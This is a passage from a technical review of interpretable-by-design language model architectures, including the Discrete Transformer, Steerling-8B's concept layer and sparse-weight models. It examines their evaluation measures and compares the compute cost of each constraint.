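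So the design fixes where each variable is and which parts of the network read it. These rules have no exceptions, and an analyst knows them before training. They satisfy Olah's demand for separate variables, but they don't ensure that each variable stands for one thing or that the program is short.

### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, aimed for shorter programs by using numbers instead of categories. In their Discrete Transformer, every coordinate of the stream is one numerical variable. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. Small MLPs do all the arithmetic, usually reading two numbers and writing one. The answer is a weighted sum of all the variables.

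Training lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1. The prediction error falls while the network is still using mixtures, and the choices settle somewhat later. The method then turns each part into code separately. It checks whether a head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest recent value. For each MLP, a search program tries formulas until one fits the recorded inputs and outputs. This search is feasible because each formula has few inputs.

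For the task of computing XOR on the last two bits, the extracted program was equivalent to

```
previous = the number one position back
v        = 3.57 * (previous - 0.41) * (current - 0.41) - 0.61
output   = -0.56 * v + 0.17 * current + 0.17 * previous
```

This version merges two attention heads that had both learned to copy the previous number.

| Current | Previous | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
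| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 |

The small errors come from rounding the coefficients. No programmer would write the code this way, but multiplying it out gives x + y − 2xy, a standard formula for XOR. Algebra can therefore simplify these programs automatically, but not the sorting program's lists of cases.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they scored 99% (adding binary numbers), 98% (balanced brackets), 67% (a task called div_3) and 2% (a physics task called "magnetic"). MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, had solved 21 of the 24. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, to which MIPS doesn't apply. However, Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search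 couldn't express, such as recognizing palindromes.

This code is an approximation, unlike the code from a Transformer Program. The method fits the formulas to examples and omits variables that barely affect the answer. Some attention heads match neither of the two copying patterns, and Zhang and colleagues treat these heads as noise after checking that they don't affect the result.

The designer can also influence which program the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally computes y + ReLU(x − y). Without MLPs, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number. In another task, Zhang and colleagues hid the two most recent outputs, and the network switched from

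yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

to the equivalent formula

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

Méloux and colleagues found that many explanations can fit the same small network. Restricting the operations removes some of that ambiguity because the extracted program must use the parts the designer supplied.

The restrictions also limit what a network of a given depth can compute. Each head copies one number and each MLP combines only a few, so the network may need more layers to combine information from all of a longer text. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models on short algorithmic tasks.

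### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck assigns names to some of a network's intermediate values rather than restricting its operations. In the version Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a classifier scores a list of human-chosen concepts, then computes its answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier might score "red crown" and "long beak" before it names the species. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the answers. If the last step is a weighted sum, the weights and scores show how much each concept contributed.

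The names can still mislead, because a concept's score can carry other information that helps the prediction, a problem called concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. Changing the score has exactly the calculated effect on the output, but the name doesn't fully describe what changed.

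No list of concepts can cover everything a language model needs to write text, so later versions add unnamed concepts whose meanings are determined during training.

### Steerling-8B and its library of concepts

Madsen, Ismail and their colleagues work at Guide Labs, which offers its model Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity, so the company has a commercial interest in the model being interpretable. Guide Labs described the 8-billion-parameter model in August 2026. It writes text by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next token.

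To make the list of concepts, Madsen and colleagues had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, removed the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 entries. About 33,600 describe content, and the others cover tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment. A smaller model then labeled each passage of the training text.

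These labels were imperfect. A language model judge scored labels from 1 (the concept is absent) to 5 (the concept is central). The smaller model's labels averaged 2.94, while those derived directly from the original tags averaged 3.50.

Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. They gave nine participants lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. The participants wrote their own names for 100 concepts and rated whether the words suggested a recognizable concept. They recognized a concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27% and saw none in 17%. Eight participants then rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

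| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' library | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from the same subject area | 2.08 |

The names are therefore about as good as the names people would choose, at least for the sampled concepts. But the word lists came from labeled passages, so the study tested the library, not the network. A concept can have a good name even if the network uses the direction assigned to that concept for something else.

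### The layer before the output

Steerling-8B uses the concepts in one additional layer, between the last transformer block and the unembedding. Let h be the vector that the last block produces. The layer writes it as

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each named concept has a learned direction Kᵢ and a strength kᵢ between 0 and 1. The 101,196 unnamed concepts have directions Uⱼ, and ε is the remainder. After the second stage of training, the layer uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

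The unembedding is linear, so the score of every possible output token splits in the same way. If Wᵧ is the unembedding vector for token y, named concept i contributes

kᵢ (Kᵢ · Wᵧ)

If the concept "football" has strength 0.9 and its direction has a dot product of 3 with the vector for the token "goal", the concept adds 2.7 to that token's score.

Madsen and colleagues emphasize that this breakdown is exact, but because they define ε as whatever the concepts leave over, it would be exact for any directions, even random ones with random names. The evidence that the concepts matter has to come from training. Training adjusts the strengths to match the labels. It also randomly drops part of the remainder, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so the model can't rely on it too heavily.

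For much of training, the layer also uses the correct labels in place of the model's own strengths. This limits leakage, because the model can't store extra information in strengths it doesn't control. By the end of the second stage, the layer always uses the model's own strengths, as it must on unlabeled text.

### How much passes through named concepts

The main measure of the concepts' role is "concept contribution":

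(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

Here "named" is the total contribution of all named concepts to a token's score, and the other terms are defined the same way. The measure was 0.876 after the second stage of training and 0.893 after training to follow instructions. It counts named and unnamed concepts together, so very different cases can get the same result, as these invented numbers show.

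| | Named | Unnamed | Remainder | Token's score | Concept contribution | Named share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5.0 | 92% | 52% |
| Case 2 | 0.1 | 5.4 | −0.5 | 5.0 | 92% | 2% |

The reported figures therefore put the named concepts' share of the prediction at no more than 88% or 89% by this measure, and the true share could be much lower. The unnamed concepts are trained to reproduce whatever the named ones miss, and an analyst has to interpret them afterward, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

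Madsen and colleagues considered removing the remainder, which would raise concept contribution to 100% by definition, but kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it. Even at 100%, most of the prediction could come from unnamed concepts.

Their other measures are more informative about the names, but each has weaknesses.

| Measure | After first stage | After second stage | After instruction training |
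|---|---|---|---|
| Error in recognizing labeled concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Match between names and favored tokens, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

The error in the first row is low mainly because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. The labeling model assigned about eight concepts to each held-out passage. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would also have an error of about 0.002.

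The second row reports a direct test of the network. A language model judge scored how well each sampled concept's name fits the tokens that the concept's direction favors most. A score of 3 means that some tokens fit but many don't, and 4 means that most fit. The average is close to 4, so a concept's name is usually a reasonable guide to its effect on the output.

The last row rose sharply during instruction training. When the named and unnamed parts carry overlapping information, the amount credited to a name depends partly on how the model happens to split the overlap between them.

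### Names at the exit

Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". In Steerling-8B, the transformer blocks before the concept layer are built like those of any other model. If the model outputs "goal" because the concept "football" is active, an analyst can read off that concept's contribution, but not how the earlier blocks activated it.

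A stripped shared library is similar. Other programs call some of its functions by name, so the file has to keep a table of their names, while its internal functions have only addresses. The table helps an analyst decide where to start, but understanding an exported function still means reverse engineering the unnamed code it calls. Exported names are more dependable than Steerling-8B's concept names in one respect, because a program that looks up the wrong name fails to find its function, while Steerling-8B can still predict well when a concept's name is partly wrong.

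Most names in the library describe what a passage is about. They give an analyst little help with the circuits discussed earlier, which depend on facts such as whether a string is open or how deeply a list is nested.

In steering experiments, Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the stream in several of the unconstrained blocks and checked whether the model then wrote about the concept. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly they added the direction. This is some evidence that earlier blocks can make little use of a direction that has a name at the output.

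They then trained the model to respond to such additions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average presence of the chosen concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the quality of the writing rose from 0.97 to 1.06. This makes the names more useful for controlling the model, but because training added this response deliberately, it doesn't show that the blocks use the same directions when they process ordinary text.

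Steerling-8B also estimates how much each input token affected the output. The method starts from the vector for a masked token and moves in small steps to the vector for the real token, adding up the effects on the output. The masked token is a natural starting point because Steerling-8B was trained with masked tokens throughout, whereas ordinary language models have no natural starting point. However, the steps in between are mixtures of the two vectors, which did not appear in training. Even an accurate estimate would not explain how the model computed the output from the input.

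## What the constraints cost in capability

Every constraint in the preceding experiments restricts training, and the researchers report the resulting loss of capability in different units. Compiled programs are a simpler place to start, because engineers have measured the overhead of one useful regularity, and two large Linux distributions have decided to accept it.

### The price of a frame pointer

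On 64-bit x86 processors, a compiler can reserve the register rbp as a frame pointer. Each function then begins by pushing its caller's rbp onto the stack and copying the stack pointer into rbp. The saved values form a chain, with a return address beside each link. A profiler interrupts a running program many times a second to see where it spends its time. At each interruption, it can follow this chain with a few memory reads and list every function that is waiting for another to finish. Keeping a frame pointer adds a few instructions to every function and leaves one fewer register for other values, so optimizing compilers normally omit it.

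The call frame records described earlier contain equivalent information, but the Linux kernel doesn't interpret them. A profiler that relies on them has to copy part of the stack at every interruption and work out the callers later, which is much slower.

In 2022, a group of engineers proposed building all of Fedora's packages with frame pointers and measured the slowdown. A GCC built this way took 2.4% longer to compile the Linux kernel, and the 3D program Blender took 2% longer to render a test scene. The speed of the compression tool zstd hardly changed, while Python's benchmarks slowed by 1% to 10%. Fedora's steering committee first rejected the proposal, then accepted it in January 2023 for Fedora 38. Canonical made the same choice for Ubuntu 24.04 and estimated the slowdown at 1% to 2% in most cases. Supporters argued that developers who can profile a whole system at any time will find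 and fix slowdowns larger than the one frame pointers cause.

The slowdown is easy to measure because the engineers compiled the same source with the same compiler and changed only one option. The resulting programs gave the same outputs and differed only in running time. A constrained neural network, however, learns something different from an unconstrained one, and its outputs differ too.

### Three units of cost

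Researchers state the cost of a constraint as extra loss at equal training compute, as extra compute at equal loss, or as points lost on benchmarks. Converting one into another requires a curve that relates loss to compute. Madsen and colleagues fitted such a curve to ordinary next-token models, using the best model size for each compute budget C:

loss ∝ C^(−0.060)

On this curve, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 13%, so a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in compute.

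| Extra loss at equal compute | Extra compute at equal loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 2.3 times |
| 15% | 10 times |
| 32% | 100 times |
| 51% | 1,000 times |

The conversion is rough because some of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text, and no amount of compute can remove it. Madsen and colleagues estimate this irreducible part at about 1.86 for their data. For a model with a loss of 2.25 and the same irreducible part, a rise of 0.04 would be about 2% of the total loss but about 10% of the loss that further training could still remove.

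Late in the first stage of Steerling-8B's training, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak while the loss stayed roughly level. Madsen and colleagues attribute the drop to a schedule that masked too many of the input tokens. A second stage, one-eighth as long, used less masking and different data. It raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%. The model had its concept layer throughout, so a benchmark gap between two models may reflect their data and schedules more than any constraint.

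Two models with nearly equal loss can also differ in how well they do on a particular task. Mack and colleagues trained one ParityTransformer with extra terms in the loss to make its features more selective. Its loss was close to the dense model's (2.842 against 2.828), but it was less accurate on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage (26.4% against 29.3%). Without the extra terms, the ParityTransformer had a loss of 2.808 and scored 31.1%.

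### The reported costs

The developers of each method measured or estimated these figures themselves.

| Constraint | Scale | Baseline | Cost | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most weights zero | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Dense models of similar capability | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, in training and in use | Gao and colleagues, OpenAI |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | Dense model of the same size, trained to similar loss | 8 to 14 times the training compute | Mack and colleagues |
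| Sparse attention | 124 million and 7 billion parameters | The same model before the extra training | Target losses 0.02 and 0.04 higher | Draye and colleagues |
| Concept layer, scaling fits | 10 million to 5 billion parameters | The same architecture without the layer | A "small, fixed" offset | Madsen and colleagues, Guide Labs |
| Concept layer, Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Open models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute | About 10% lower average score | Madsen and colleagues, Guide Labs |

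The figure for sparse weights is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The others come from specific comparisons, and each depends on the baseline.

### The ParityTransformer's baseline

Mack and colleagues trained a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters on 3.0 billion tokens. A ParityTransformer of the same size needed 20 billion tokens, or 6.7 times as many, to reach a similar loss. It also took 1.22 times as long per token on the same hardware, so training took about 8 times as long in total (6.7 × 1.22). The same calculation works for their smaller models, where the number of levels refers to the search for active features.

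| Model | Tokens, ParityTransformer and dense | Ratio of tokens | Time per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 20 billion and 3.0 billion | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8 |
| 205 million parameters, two levels | 20 billion and 2.13 billion | 9.4 | 1.47 | 14 |
| 205 million parameters, three levels | 20 billion and 2.13 billion | 9.4 | 2.06 | 19 |

Mack and colleagues report a capability loss of 8 to 14 at 1.3 billion parameters, but the 14 matches the figure for their smaller two-level model. The loss was lower at the larger size, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

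The baseline also understates the tax for a developer who could choose any dense model. The large dense model was trained on only 2.3 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for using compute efficiently is about 20. By the scaling formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a smaller dense model trained for longer, with about 260 million parameters and 8.6 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with roughly 40% less compute. That would raise the tax from 8 to about 14. This correction is rough because the formula comes from different data and a different training setup. The ParityTransformer might also do better at a different size.

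### The baselines for sparse attention and Steerling-8B

Draye and colleagues compared each sparse model with its own original, which removes most differences in data and architecture. By the curve above, the increase in target loss is equivalent to losing about 10% of GPT-2's training compute and about a third of OLMo-7B's. But the sparse models also received further training that the originals didn't, and the comparison doesn't account for what the originals might have gained from it. The texts were also short, with 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo-7B. A model that can do without 99.6% of its attention connections on 512 tokens might need more of them to find a detail in a long document.

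For the scaling fits, Madsen and colleagues trained the same architectures with and without the concept layer, on the same data and at many sizes. Of these comparisons, this is the closest to compiling a program with one option changed. The "fixed" offset is a difference between exponents, so the difference in loss isn't fixed. Adding the layer changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models, and from −0.053 to −0.072 for models that fill in masked tokens, as Steerling-8B does. A difference of 0.010 between exponents changes the ratio between the losses by 2.3% with every tenfold increase in compute.

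Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curve for models with the concept layer to the weakness of the smallest ones, in which the layer holds up to 89% of the parameters. That share falls to about 4% at 8 billion parameters. They don't conclude that models with the layer catch up with ordinary ones and eventually overtake them, though the new exponents imply this if taken literally. The fits therefore show no sign that the reduction in capability grows with scale. They don't measure it at 8 billion parameters, though, since the largest compute target for the ordinary models was 10²⁰ operations and Steerling-8B used about 760 times as much.

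Guide Labs has no ordinary 8-billion-parameter model to compare with Steerling-8B, so it checked whether results from its small models with the concept layer predicted Steerling-8B's loss. The predicted loss was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72. On the curve relating loss to compute for ordinary models of the same type, a difference of that size corresponds to about a factor of two in compute, so the check could miss a moderate penalty from the concept layer at full scale.

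Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, 11% below the 57.8 average of six open models. The concept layer is only one of many differences that could explain this gap. All six open models were trained with more compute, which favors them, and on different data. Only one of them, LLaDA 8B, generates text by filling in masked tokens, as Steerling-8B does.

Steerling-8B averaged higher than two older models, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but only because of GSM8K. It scored 44.4 on that benchmark after a second stage of training that included extra math data, while LLaMA2 7B scored 13.1 and DeepSeek 7B scored 17.4. On the other six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 52.9, and the older models averaged 54.0 and 54.6. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 45.4 for five open models. Neither comparison shows how much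 of the difference the concept layer caused.

### Zeros that hardware can't skip

Some of these drawbacks come from running a sparse network on hardware built for dense arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second in its Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and about 60 trillion in its other units. Nonzero weights in scattered positions don't form full blocks, so a program must either multiply the zeros too or use the slower units.

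The slower units do arithmetic at about 6% of the speed of the faster ones (60/989), so by arithmetic speed alone they should finish sooner once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In tests by Gao and colleagues, they finished sooner only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory takes extra time.

Even when 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, the training method computes an update for every weight, because zeroed weights can become nonzero again. The optimizer also stores running averages for every weight, and the model is dense when training begins. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important running averages, but this made training noticeably worse.

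They expect better software to remove part of the overhead but don't expect any hardware to remove all of it, because a chip for scattered weights needs wiring from every memory location to every arithmetic unit. That wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic.

Giving up superposition may also add overhead. In theory, a network with one feature per neuron needs many more neurons but not more connections, so much of the overhead would disappear if zero weights took little compute. The ParityTransformer provides some evidence about what would remain. At 1.3 billion parameters, its eightfold overhead is the product of a factor of 1.22 from taking longer per token and a factor of 6.7 from learning less from each token. Faster arithmetic wouldn't change the second factor.

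Mack and colleagues had already removed most of the hardware slowdown by computing their dictionary from a formula. When they put an ordinary learned dictionary into the same model, training took 3.15 times as long per token as it did for the dense model. In the small three-level model, it took 16.4 times as long. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining factor of 6.7 is unavoidable. Some of it may come from training settings, which researchers have tuned for years on dense models but hardly at all on this design.

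### A frontier that moves with size

Gao and colleagues plotted each weight-sparse model's loss against the average number of connections in its circuits. The models with the best combinations of the two form a frontier. With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and also improves the predictions.

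The additional zeros help because the nonzero weights can go in more places. Suppose a model has one million nonzero weights. Specifying their positions takes about 8.1 million bits if there are 100 million possible positions, and about 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. The wider network can therefore express more with the same number of connections, and an analyst has fewer connections to read per neuron.

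On current hardware, this improvement requires much more compute, because the computer still stores and multiplies most of the zeros. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 30 million nonzero weights has 30 billion weights in total. By comparison, the smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, nearly all nonzero.

The frontier has held only for small models. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues list training instability and scalability as their method's main limitations. Longer training generally lowered the loss but made the circuits larger, so a developer can't recover the lost capability simply by training on more text.

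The direction of the trade-off also depends on how one measures interpretability. Allowing fewer nonzero weights is better when the measure is circuit size. But when Gao and colleagues restricted each unit in a circuit to two possible values, allowing more nonzero weights generally helped, although the results were noisy.

### A tax as a delay

A compute tax is easier to judge as a delay. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. If a constraint multiplies the required compute by T, a developer with a fixed budget has to wait t years until 6ᵗ = T:

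t = log T / log 6

For a tenfold tax, this is 2.30/1.79, or about 1.3 years. For a thousandfold tax, it is 6.91/1.79, or about 3.9 years.

Algorithms may also improve faster than estimated. The table compares the estimated rate with two hypothetical rates, one twice as fast (a sixfold gain every six months) and one seven times as fast.

| Tax | Sixfold gain a year | Twice as fast | Seven times as fast |
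|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.2 years | 7 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 1.3 years | 8 months | 2 months |
| 100 times | 2.6 years | 15 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 times | 3.9 years | 23 months | 7 months |

Faster progress shortens the delay but doesn't shrink the gap in capability. If the constraints mean that training takes ten times the compute, a constrained model is at any moment only as good as an unconstrained model trained with a tenth as much. Competitors gain more during each month of delay when progress is fast, so a developer may find a two-month delay then as hard to accept as a year's delay when progress is slow.

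The calculation assumes that the tax stays constant as models grow and that new algorithms help constrained models as much as ordinary ones. Only the fits for Steerling-8B test the first assumption over many model sizes, and they cover the kind of constraint with the smallest tax. Nobody has tested the second assumption. An optimizer tuned for dense networks, for example, may help much less when almost every weight is zero.

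The delay also accounts only for training. The factor of 100 to 1,000 for sparse weights applies every time someone uses the model, like the slowdown from frame pointers, whereas most of the ParityTransformer's overhead is a one-time use of extra training tokens. For a model with many users, that difference could matter more than the amount of compute needed for training.

### What each cost buys

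Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability methods on five dimensions. An explanation should give each component credit in line with its real effect, cover most of the behavior, and stay the same under irrelevant changes such as a new random seed. The components should be necessary and sufficient for the behavior, and the explanation should help people predict or repair the model. The four methods' main results fall on different dimensions, so the methods give up capability for different benefits.

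Circuits that are 16 times smaller at equal loss give an analyst less to read. Gao and colleagues tested whether these circuits were necessary and sufficient, though the replication exposed weaknesses in those tests. But a small circuit can still be hard to understand. A high probing score doesn't establish that the model uses the probed features. Concept alignment comes closer to helping people understand the model, but it covers only the tokens that a named direction favors.

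The benefits of a constraint also have to be compared with what an analyst can get without it. The ParityTransformer did only slightly better on probing than a sparse autoencoder on the dense model, and that improvement alone would not justify eight times the training compute. The stronger justification is that the ParityTransformer's MLPs have to use the features an analyst sees.

The cheaper constraints leave more of the network free.

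| Method | What the constraint covers | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Nearly every weight matrix | What each remaining connection means |
| ParityTransformer | The input to every MLP | Attention, and the computation inside each MLP |
| Sparse attention | Which tokens a head copies information from | What the head copies, and all the MLPs |
| Concept layer | The step from the last block to the output | Every transformer block |

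The performance penalty shrinks roughly in row order, from a factor of hundreds to a few percent or an offset too small to measure well. This makes sense, because a network with only one constrained step can learn to do the difficult work elsewhere. Steerling-8B can use superposition in all its blocks and only has to express the result in concepts at the end. The penalty from its concept layer would be small even if superposition were essential to the model's ability, so it is not evidence that a fully interpretable network would also have a small penalty.

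With only four methods, the pattern could have other causes. Much of the inefficiency of sparse weights comes from hardware, and a chip that handled scattered zeros well could bring that method closer to the ParityTransformer, which would still need its extra training tokens.
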